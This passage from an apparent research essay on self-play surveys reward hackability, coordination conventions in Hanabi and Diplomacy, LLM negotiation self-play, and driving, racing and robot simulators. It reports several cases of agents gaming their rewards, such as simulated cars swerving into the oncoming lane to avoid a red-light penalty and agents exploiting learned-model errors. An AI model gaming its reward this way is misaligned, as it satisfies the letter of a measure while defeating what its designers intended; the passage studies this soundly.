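The passing attack on KataGo fits this definition. Suppose the opponent is KataGo without search, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Let π be an exact copy of KataGo and π′ the adversary that wins by passing. The copy averages about 0.5 whether people or the program score the games. The adversary averages 0.999 when the program scores them, but close to 0 when people do. Go as the program scores it and Go as people score it are therefore a hackable pair, even though both give the same result in almost every game between sensible players.

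Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every possible policy, including those that choose actions at random, two measures are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's average reward is calculated by multiplying the reward for each action in each situation by how often the policy takes that action there, then adding the results. A small change in these frequencies therefore changes each measure's average in proportion to that measure's rewards. Unless the two sets of rewards are equivalent apart from scale, some small change will raise one average and lower the other.

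By this definition, even a scoring rule that is wrong in only a few positions is hackable. But the theorem concerns whether some policy could exploit the error, and training may never find that policy. Skalse and colleagues also show that when the set of policies is finite, two measures can differ and still be unhackable. This helps explain why a closed game is safer than a setting where the agent has open access to a computer. AlphaZero's designers allowed only legal moves, which removed every policy that wins by tampering with the score.

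Under this definition, a game's outcome is impossible to cheat if the goal is simply to win the game as coded. J₁ and J₂ are then the same measure, so no two policies can rank differently on them, whatever the code rewards. By that measure, the adversary that tricks KataGo into passing is a good player against KataGo, and a tic-tac-toe player that crashes its opponents is a good player against them. The guarantee no longer holds for any other goal, such as playing Go as people understand it or being hard for anyone to beat.

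Go players are free to define a win by Tromp-Taylor rules, but a carmaker can't make its cars safe by defining good driving as whatever its simulator rewards.

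## Is an exact win condition enough when the game is not zero-sum?

Go and chess have exact outcomes and are two-player zero-sum games, so either property could explain why self-play does so well in them. To separate the two, we need games that a computer can score exactly but in which one player's gain is not the other's loss.

In the ultimatum game, a simple case, one player proposes how to split 10 units, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player accepts, both take their shares, and if not, both get nothing, so scoring the game requires no judgment.

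Suppose an agent learns this game by playing both roles against itself. As the responder, it learns to accept any offer above zero, because 1 unit is better than none. As the proposer, it then learns to offer 1 and keep 9. Suppose it then plays with people who, to use invented numbers, reject 60% of offers of 1 and accept 95% of offers of 4. Offering 1 earns the agent 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 units on average, and offering 4 earns 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. Offering 1 would be better only if people accepted it more than 63% of the time, and the rules don't determine how often they will.

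*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) describes a robust pattern in which people playing this game strongly prefer fairness, even when it costs them money.

A minimax player in Go can ignore its opponent's unusual preferences, because odd moves can hurt only the opponent. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer of 1 unit out of 10 gives up 1 unit and costs the proposer 9. The agent therefore needs to know what its partner will do, and playing against a copy of itself is a poor way to learn this.

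### Private conventions

This problem can appear even when the players' interests don't conflict. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine two strangers who each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 point if they both choose the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if their choices differ. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers and gets a perfect score with its copy. But two agents trained separately will pick the same lever only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Strangers should choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, but self-play never learns to choose it because it scores lower in training.

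Hu and colleagues found the same thing in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and ranks, and try to play the cards in order for up to 25 points. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. One agent gave a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

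These agents learned very well from an exact score and didn't cheat. If the same program always fills every seat, the 23.97 is the score that matters. Their private code is a problem only when the partner is a person or a different program.

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes what the agent trains for. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies (π₁, π₂) with the highest joint score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average, over φ, of

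J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so each agent trains with its colours shuffled separately. What one agent sees as blue may be red to the other, and a code that depends on blue stops working. In the lever game, the relabelling shuffles the nine 1-point levers but leaves the 0.9 lever where it is, so the agent learns to choose that one.

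With other-play, agents from separate runs averaged 15.32 together instead of 2.52. An extra training task, in which agents predict whether a card is playable, raised the average to 17.65 alone and to 22.07 combined with other-play. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. The test was small, but the self-play bot was strong and had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points.

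### The same rules with two players and with seven

Diplomacy provides a cleaner comparison because the same rules work with different numbers of players. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, competing to capture its 34 supply centres. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time, and a unit can spend its turn supporting another player's unit. In the "no-press" variant, players cannot talk, so they can show their intentions only through their moves.

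Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it averaged 78% of the points against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. In the full seven-player game, one DORA against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, got 11.0%, below the 14.3% that equal players would average. One SearchBot against six DORAs got 1.1%.

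DORA had therefore learned to play very well with copies of itself, but not with agents trained the same way from a different random starting point. When one agent from one training run joined six from another, it scored 7.5%, and with the runs reversed the lone agent scored 3.2%. To capture a centre, two allies often have to agree on which of them attacks and which supports, and the support order fails unless it matches the attack exactly. Either arrangement is stable once everyone expects it. Game theorists call the problem of settling on one of several such arrangements equilibrium selection.

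Full Diplomacy is zero-sum too, since the players' shares of the points always add up to the same total, but the minimax guarantee covers only two-player games. With seven players, two can gain together at a third's expense, so cooperation becomes worth learning. Self-play can still work without the guarantee. Programs trained by self-play beat top professionals at six-player poker, although that game leaves little room for alliances.

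### Adding people as an anchor

In 2022 the same group found a way to keep self-play and still get an agent that plays well with people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human games. Its strategy, written τ, is called the anchor. During self-play, each player then tries to maximise

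u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ)

Here u(π) is the usual payoff from strategy π, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions of π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)). It is zero when the player acts exactly like the imitation network, and it grows as the player puts more weight on moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets the price of straying from human play. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best strategy under this formula is

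π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the average payoff of action a. The agent starts from the human probabilities and shifts them towards whatever pays, and a small λ allows bigger shifts.

In the invented ultimatum game, people accept an offer of 1 with probability 0.4, and accepting pays the responder 1 more than rejecting. With λ = 1, the responder's weight is 0.4 × e, or about 1.09, on accepting and 0.6 on rejecting, so it accepts 64% of the time.

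| λ for the responder | Accepts an offer of 1 | Proposer's average from offering 1 | Proposer's average from offering 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (copies people) | 40% | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 42% | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 64% | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 9.0 | 6.0 |

With a strong anchor, a proposer that maximises only its own payoff learns to offer 4. With a weak one, it goes back to offering 1. Bakhtin and colleagues use this difference in their agent, Diplodocus. It models the other players as following the anchor to varying degrees but uses a small λ for its own play, so it can look for strong moves against opponents who behave roughly like people.

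The tournament that tested Diplodocus had 200 games, each with one bot and six people, and 62 people took part in total. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, against 13% for DORA. The margin of error was about 4 percentage points, so the tournament can't show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, but its lead over DORA is large.

Human data didn't help much when it was only the starting point. One comparison agent began with networks trained on human games and then continued with ordinary self-play. Against a mixed group of bots it scored 15%, hardly more than DORA's 13%, while the two anchored agents scored 28% and 29%. The comparison agent's moves had drifted away from human ones during training, which the anchored agents' penalty counters by applying throughout.

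Cicero, which came later in 2022, plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players talk to each other. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues penalised Cicero for straying from human behaviour during self-play and trained its language model on messages from human games. Over 40 games in an online league, it averaged more than double the human players' score. English is itself a convention, and agents that learn from scratch have no reason to arrive at it, however much computing power they have.

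The same approach worked in Hanabi. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that agents trained with human data outscored human experts when each played with strangers, but experts did better than the agents when playing with other experts.

In all of these games, the score defines success exactly, but information about how partners behave has to come from human data. Somebody still has to choose whose games to learn from and set λ. Cicero's data came from 125,261 games on a single website, so it learned the habits of that site's players.

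### Language models start with human habits

A language model learns from human text before self-play, so it may already know many of the conventions that DORA lacked. Liao, Tomlin and Klein tested this in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) with Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The items are worth at most 10 points in total to each player, and each player's point values are private. The players exchange messages and then submit their claims, and if the claims are incompatible, both get zero.

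The researchers could change the kind of game by changing only the reward, which was a player's own points plus a weight times the other player's points. A weight of 0 gave the original mixed game, 1 made it fully cooperative, and −1 made it zero-sum. In each of ten rounds of training, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself, and the researchers trained it further on the dialogues that scored above average. They tested the models trained on the mixed and cooperative games with people.

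| Version | Self-play score, before → after | Score with people, before → after | Agreements with people, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13% → 77% |
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 (best round) | 33% → 64% |

The gains carried over to games with people in both versions, unlike DORA's. Most of the improvement, though, came from learning to follow the rules and finish the game, and the model learned little about negotiating. The untrained model invented items and contradicted its own offers, and it reached agreement with a copy of itself in only 7% of games. Liao and colleagues found that scores did not rise with training when they counted only the mixed games with people that ended in a deal. Even after training, only 49% of the mixed games with people ended in a deal that neither side could improve on without hurting the other.

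The zero-sum version, the only one with a theoretical guarantee, did worst. The model got better at reaching agreements with itself but didn't improve against GPT-4. The rules help explain why. Any deal that gives one player a positive reward gives the other a negative one, and either player can secure 0 by refusing every deal. No strategy can guarantee more than 0, so although the theoretical guarantee holds, the minimax strategy is never to agree, which nobody would want a negotiator to learn.

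Later work shows that a model can lose its human habits under stronger training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several families of language models by self-play on games with exact payoffs. In one game, two players divide ten coins. Each gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They send each other a message and then say how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, each gets five, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player. If the player with the winning hand always gets all ten coins, and each player has the winning hand equally often, they average 50 each.

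All the models ended up playing greedily. They told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin. This differs from the result of Liao and colleagues, probably because the two games have different rules, though both define payoffs exactly. In Deal or No Deal, two greedy claims leave both players with nothing, so training removes them. In the coin game, the formula divides the coins whatever the players ask for, so a greedy claim always benefits the player who makes it.

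Other evidence suggests that payoffs don't determine how language models play together. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on the same 38 games. The models behaved similarly in competitive games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes large models that always cooperate with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. When paired with a smaller model that betrays its partner, they soon betray it too, which a good score against a copy would not have predicted.

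In Hanabi, language models play better with unfamiliar partners than earlier agents did. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found that a pair of different models scores between what each scores with a copy of itself, whereas the scores of agents trained from scratch often collapse when they play with unfamiliar partners. This is probably because the models learned from similar human text. That shared background has gaps, as a small game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching on a light, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal.

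If Alice and Bob have not agreed on what the light means, Bob guesses right half the time, so the signal earns 0 on average, while removing the wall always earns 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, used the light to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean "dog". Each model's written reasoning included an argument that its own reading was the usual one. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3-14B found the safe strategy of removing the wall, but the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not.

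### Could a better definition of a solution replace the human data?

These failures could come from the learning rule rather than from missing information. Ordinary self-play trains an agent to do well against its copy, and a rule with a better aim might not need people. Other-play is one such rule, and Piche and colleagues tested another, called Advantage Alignment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action becomes more likely if it did better than expected for the agent. Advantage Alignment adds a term for how much the action helped the other player, multiplied by how well the agent has recently been doing. The agent therefore learns to favour actions that help its partner after it has been treated well, and actions that hurt its partner after it has been exploited.

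Trained this way in the coin game, the model averaged 41.6 when playing its copy, well above the 27.5 from greedy play. It was also hard to exploit, scoring 26.2 to a greedy opponent's 30.0. A model trained to maximise the two players' total scored higher with its copy, at 49.9, but got only 17.5 to a greedy opponent's 50.6. The method isn't dependable yet, since two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play and all three attempts with a different model family broke down. But the results are good evidence that a better rule can prevent greedy play without new human data.

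Conventions are harder, because a rule that uses only the payoffs has to treat options alike if they differ only in their labels. Such a rule can't determine which side of the road a country drives on, since both sides are equally good and the answer depends on what everyone else already does. If people had all settled on the third 1-point lever, an other-play agent would still pull the 0.9 lever and score nothing. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) likewise criticises other-play and similar methods for avoiding specialised conventions and so failing with partners who use them.

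Other-play also relies on information from people in less obvious ways. Its designers told it that Hanabi's colours were interchangeable. Hu and colleagues' proof that it is the best available rule assumes that the partner uses it too, which depends on an agreement between the two designers. Hayler and colleagues make such an agreement explicit by giving their models the same written principles for coordinating with strangers. The models then consistently chose the safe 5 points. A program can also find such principles automatically, but the models still have to share them.

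Another way to avoid human data is to put human preferences into the payoff. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* gives agents in the ultimatum game a fairness objective alongside their own earnings. This could produce better offers than plain self-play, but it is reward engineering, because someone has to decide what counts as fair and how much weight to give it.

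In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues judged that methods without human data had shown some success in simplified settings, but not in large games that call for cooperation with people. Researchers have since tried to reduce the human data needed rather than eliminate it. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) released just 3,079 human games of Hanabi for training and tested the resulting agents with stand-in players built from a much larger collection. A better learning rule may well reduce how much an agent has to learn from people. In the ultimatum game, it could lead an agent to expect that some people will refuse a bad offer, but the agent would still need data about people to learn that 60% of them refuse an offer of 1.

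## What happens when self-play is taken to driving, racing and robot sport?

A Go program can practise in a perfect copy of Go, because the rules define the game completely. A driving simulator has to approximate tyres, traffic law and other drivers, and its developers choose what to leave out. Driving is therefore a good test of the premise that self-play needs a simulator that is free of error and takes little compute. Current traffic simulators take very little compute but leave a lot out.

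### A very cheap simulation of traffic

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a traffic simulator built at Apple. Every road user is a rectangle on a map. The program gives each agent the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, without simulating cameras. It detects crashes but doesn't calculate what happens to the cars afterwards. These shortcuts let one computer with eight graphics processors run 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 agents, and produce 42 years of driving experience per hour. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days and, at under $5 per million kilometres, costs less than $8,000.

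The same neural network controls all the agents, from pedestrians to lorries. Each agent has to reach a series of points on one of eight maps, which the program stretches and mirrors to make more variants. Nobody scripts the traffic, so merges, jams and crowded roundabouts arise from the agents' attempts to reach their points.

Once the agents had become good drivers, bugs in the simulator accounted for most of the remaining incidents. For example, the map files had gaps between lanes, some less than a millimetre wide, and the program recorded a car that touched one as having left the road. The team repeatedly watched videos of the incidents, separated coding errors from bad driving, fixed the errors and retrained the agents. They also made the program count any point within 15 cm of the road as on it.

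### What replaces the result of the game

A drive has no final position that a rule could use to pick a winner, so Gigaflow's designers wrote ten reward terms. At the start of each episode, the program randomly draws each agent's weights for most of these terms from ranges the designers chose.

| Behaviour | Effect on the reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | Fixed, but "reaching" means getting within 2 to 12 m |
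| Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Harsh acceleration, cornering or jerks | −weight for each limit exceeded, at every time step | 0 to 0.1 |
| Heading along the lane | Small bonus for staying parallel, penalty for facing the wrong way | 0.00025 to 0.025 per second, with a further weight of 0 to 1 on speed in the wrong direction |
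| Position in the lane | Penalty that grows with distance from a preferred line | 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second, with the line up to 0.5 m off centre |
| Moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | Small bonus | Fixed at 0.0025 per second |
| Reversing | −weight | 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −weight | 0 to 1 |
| Taking time, except when stationary | Tiny penalty | Fixed at 0.000025 per second |

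An agent with a collision weight of 0 that hits a car at 10 metres per second loses 1 point, the value of one waypoint. An agent with a weight of 3 loses 4 points. Reckless and cautious drivers therefore share the same roads, and each agent sees only its own weights, so it has to cope with drivers whose priorities it doesn't know. After training, the designers can set the weights to get the kind of driver they want. They can wait until then to decide how much delay a safer manoeuvre is worth, but somebody would have to decide before the car was deployed.

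Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also kept red lights short in training to make up for a fault in the reward. Training discounts later rewards, here by a factor of 0.999 for every 0.3 simulated seconds, so waiting lowers their present value. Suppose an agent expects to earn 2 more points on its journey. A 10-second wait at a red light lowers the present value of those points by about 3%, or 0.07 points, and a 60-second wait lowers it by 18%, or 0.36 points. If the penalty for running the light is 0.3 points, the agent does better to wait at the short light and, when the road is clear, run the long one. The red lights in training lasted 10 seconds or less, and the agents also waited at longer ones in tests.

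Gigaflow's developers call their reward function minimalistic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites Gigaflow as a case of labour-intensive reward engineering and counts nine individually tuned terms, presumably treating the two lane terms as one. Ten short formulas aren't many for a task as complicated as driving, but AlphaZero needed only the result of each game.

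### How well the agents drive

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained network, which had never seen human driving data, on three outside benchmarks without further training. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan, where the best earlier result was 92.2. On Waymax, it scored 99.16 on a combined measure that the researchers devised, against at most 94.3 for the methods it was compared with. On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, it scored 93, 99 and 92, while an expert program designed for CARLA scored 90, 92 and 83 in the same set-up.

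These results are impressive but don't show that the network can drive among people. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars start where real cars were recorded, then follow a simple car-following formula. The benchmarks also define good driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as a collision, while nuPlan ignores it. In a separate test, Gigaflow's agents averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. However, every other car in that test was a copy of the same agent with its weights set for safety.

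In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu tried to reproduce the approach on a map of their city. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and their better driver practised for 57 simulated years instead of 9,500. It scored 29 on the CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93.

Some of its failures were reward hacking. In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters a junction, and an agent loses points for crossing the line on red. The agent learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane, which had no line, and driving past the light. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the Tartu simulator, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not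 fully inside the junction when the light turns red. Gigaflow modelled lights in much the same way as the Tartu simulator, but its agents rarely ran red lights, and Sisask and colleagues can't explain why.

They also staged 63 encounters in which a car on a side road should give way to a car on a main road. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the give-way line from the agents changed what happened in only one encounter. Like the Hanabi agents, the cars had a convention that worked with copies of themselves but had little to do with the one people use. The obvious remedy is to reward proper yielding, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

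Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, put more of the traffic law into the simulator. At a stop sign, a car must stay below a set speed for a set time before it may go. They also scripted things that self-play doesn't produce, such as roadworks, crashed cars and pedestrians who cross in the wrong place. Trained with a reward modelled on Gigaflow's and no human demonstrations, their network scored 94.19 on nuPlan. It also learned to drive on the left in places where people do, because the maps record the direction of each lane and the reward penalises facing the wrong way.

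### A little human driving

Human data can replace some of these rules. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, rewarded their agents only for reaching a destination and penalised them for straying from human behaviour, which was taken from 30 minutes of recorded driving. Bakhtin and colleagues used a similar penalty in Diplomacy. Without the penalty, the driving agents collided 4.0% of the time among copies of themselves and 24.2% of the time among cars that replayed recordings of human drivers. With it, the rates were 3.0% and 10.1%. These rates are for the scenes used in training, and collisions were more frequent in new scenes.

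The 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues used over a hundred times as much self-play, again with 30 minutes of human data. Agents earned 1 point for arriving and lost 1 for crashing or leaving the road. When driving among replayed human drivers, agents trained by pure self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, compared with 0.7% for those trained with the human penalty and 1.6% for an agent trained by imitation on 52 days of driving. The penalty also reduced the share of collisions above 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, from 23.3% to 2.0%.

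Much of the improvement came from slowing down. The pure self-play cars finished their journeys in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for the others. The agents hurried because discounting made an early arrival worth more, even though the reward didn't include speed.

The replayed drivers can't react, so some collisions are unavoidable, and the tests show only roughly how well the agents would drive among real people. On the 200 hardest scenes, the agents trained with human data still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. It is also unclear how much human data is best and where it should come from. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving as its reference, while *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play on a new city's map to adapt a driving policy without recordings from that city.

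### Racing under stewards

A motor race has an exact result, the finishing order, but drivers also have to follow ambiguous rules of sportsmanship. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sony AI trained an agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, for a realistic PlayStation racing game. In serious races, human judges called stewards review collisions and decide who to penalize, considering factors such as how the contact affected each car's race. The agent received data from the game on when cars had touched, but not on who was to blame.

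The designers rewarded the agent for progress round the track and penalised it for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing grip. This was enough for superhuman lap times, but not for racing. The agent learned to follow fast opponents, because following earned plenty of progress without the risk of a crash. The designers then added a reward for gaining distance on nearby opponents and an equal penalty for falling back.

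The designers at first tried to set collision penalties according to who was at fault. As they modelled blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. One likely reason is that an agent trained with a precise rule about blame can also learn how much contact it can get away with. For the final races, the designers penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it, and added a further penalty if the contact was probably unacceptable. This matched the rules of racing less closely, since it punished victims too, but it produced better behaviour.

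Self-play caused a different problem, because an agent that had raced only copies of itself wasn't ready for people, who may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than it would. It would run into the car in front and get the penalty. In Go, by contrast, an opponent's poor move can only help you. Wurman and colleagues trained the agent against a mixture of opponents, including earlier versions of itself and the game's slower built-in drivers. The mixture mattered because an agent trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive.

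An agent can practise some skills only if its opponent cooperates. It can learn slipstream passing only if a car is ahead of it on a long straight, and if that car always keeps right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. A retired competitive player helped the designers choose situations like this, in which simple scripted drivers took particular lines.

In October 2021, four cars driven by Sophy raced four of the world's best players on three tracks and scored 104 points to 52. The agent had learned to win and to satisfy the stewards, but it learned what the stewards would accept through penalties that people chose, tested and rewrote.

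### From the simulator to a physical robot

Sophy raced in the same game it had trained in. A robot has to leave its simulator, where the motors, air and ground never behave quite as they do in reality. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the program varies the physical settings from one episode to the next. If ξ stands for one choice of settings, such as friction and weight, and J(π, ξ) is the average reward that policy π earns under them, training maximises

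the average of J(π, ξ) over ξ drawn from a chosen range.

Designers have to choose the range of training conditions, hoping that it includes something close to reality. A policy that must work under widely varying conditions may have to be more cautious than one built for the real machine.

This matters even between two simulators, as the Tartu cars show. Early on, they took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, so Sisask and colleagues added a limit on grip that varied from car to car. They also multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, so the agents couldn't assume a steering command would have an exact effect and had to correct as they went. Without this variation, the agents made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond less directly to the controls.

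Drone racing provides the best evidence that skills learned through self-play can transfer to the real world. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing drones against a league of other agents. The drones beat a champion-level human pilot at speeds above 22 metres per second, and collided half as often as the best agents trained alone.

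Clark reports in *Import AI 460* that training took about 27 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The researchers varied the drones' dynamics and starting conditions, and approximately simulated the air that each drone pushes down onto those below it. The drones learned to block opponents and to hold back when overtaking was unsafe. They then flew real races without training on real flights.

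In one-against-one races, the agent completed the course in all five trials, while the pilot, a five-time Swiss champion, averaged 53%. Five trials is a small number, and the program controlled the drones from a computer over a network, but these were real flights against a person.

Humanoid soccer is much closer to a bare win condition. *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the robotics company Skild AI's own announcement from 23 September, describes a policy that trained against recent versions of itself with a single objective, to score. At first it could barely walk. Over 140 years of simulated play, it learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. The company then transferred it to a robot.

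Skild AI shows video of a match but gives no score, number of games or measure of the opponent's strength, so it is hard to tell how well the robot plays. Scoring was the only objective in the last stage of training, but the policy didn't have to learn everything from scoring because it started from a general model that had learned from human videos, teleoperated robots and other sources.

### When the simulator is learned

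If nobody can write a good simulator, a program may be able to learn one. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, did this for board games. Its search used a learned model in place of the rules that AlphaZero's search relied on. The model predicted what the search needed, such as who was likely to win after a series of moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. However, a program with the real rules still ran the games that MuZero trained on and decided who had won.

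An agent that optimises against a learned model tends to find the model's errors. Suppose that 100 moves are all truly worth 0, and that the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The move with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 0.25 on average, entirely because of error. In Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), an agent practised dodging fireballs inside a learned model of a video game. It found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting, which was useless in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model's predictions more random.

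MuZero could correct such errors because they would show up in its next real game, and a game of Go is quick and easy to run. A robot would need more practice on the physical machine, which the simulator was meant to reduce.

A learned simulator doesn't supply a good opponent either. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one agent practised in sequences generated by a learned model but faced only one fixed opponent. Over 20 matches, it beat that opponent by 14.5 to 0.1 on average. Against an agent that had also trained by self-play, it lost by 0.7 to 14.3. The researchers had hoped that the variety in the generated sequences would prepare it for new opponents, but it did not.

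### Which tasks meet the premise, and at what price?

Gran Turismo is accurate enough because the simulator is the game that people play, but it was the slowest of these simulators because it runs only in real time. Sony used 10 to 20 PlayStations, each with up to 20 cars, to train Sophy, which drove for more than 45,000 hours. Gigaflow simulates that much driving in about seven minutes.

In drone racing, the simulator takes little compute to run and is close enough to reality for the results to carry over to real flight. Researchers can measure one small aircraft and approximate the air around it, and there is rarely any dispute about who won a race. Most of the work was modelling the physics and choosing how much to vary it.

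Driving meets only part of the premise. The movement of cars on a map takes little computation to simulate, and self-play on it produces skilful drivers. But Gigaflow and the Tartu simulator do not model cameras and other sensors in detail, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that their policy has not yet been tested in the physical world. Developers also have to supply the behaviour of other drivers, using randomised weights, scripted characters or recordings of people. The computing costs a few thousand dollars at most, so most of the cost is people's work on the reward, the traffic rules and the bugs.

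Skild AI says it is extending its method to everyday tasks, and asks what longer training might achieve on a virtual construction site or in a virtual factory or home. A home simulator would have to model many kinds of objects and materials accurately, and tidying a kitchen has no win condition as clear as a ball crossing a goal line.

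## Do self-made curricula move the specification problem into the rules and the environment?

To teach a robot housework, someone would have to build virtual kitchens and decide what the robot should practise in them. Competition between agents might generate the practice tasks instead. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents kept creating problems for each other that nobody had written down, and some researchers hope that a simple contest in a rich enough world could teach agents a full range of skills this way. How much work this saves depends on how much the designers must first build into the world.

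### Competition as a source of problems

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, argue for this hope using a one-player version of Go. The player puts black stones on an empty board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this puzzle into Go.

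The environment limits how clever an agent that trains alone can become, so researchers who want more capable agents have to keep building new environments, which is about as laborious as designing video games. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem" and propose the autocurriculum as a solution. When an opponent changes its strategy, the agent explores because its old habits no longer earn reward, and nobody has to redesign the environment. Leibo and colleagues think evolution worked in a similar way. For example, early photosynthesising organisms filled the air with oxygen, and later species adapted to it.

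Leibo and colleagues say that such curricula can emerge "without any need for environmental engineering". Their Go example supports a weaker claim, because the second player made the game deep only with the help of rules that allow a huge number of strategies. Tic-tac-toe also has a second player, but two learners would soon draw every game. Leibo and colleagues expect contests with few strategies to settle at an equilibrium, and contests like rock-paper-scissors to repeat the same challenges forever. They answer "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula will produce enough variety to solve the "problem problem". They suggest that people escaped the cycles because human culture preserves old innovations for so long.

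### Hide-and-seek, piece by piece

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, describe the OpenAI experiment. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls and rooms. While every hider is out of sight, the hiders score 1 and the seekers −1. When a seeker can see any hider, the scores are reversed. The designers gave no reward for touching an object, but they did supply several other things:

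- **A preparation phase.** For the first 96 of the 240 time steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to build.
- **Movable objects.** The arena contains three to nine boxes, at least three of them elongated, and two ramps.
- **Locks.** An agent can lock an object in place, and only its own team can unlock it.
- **A boundary.** An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square loses 10 points.

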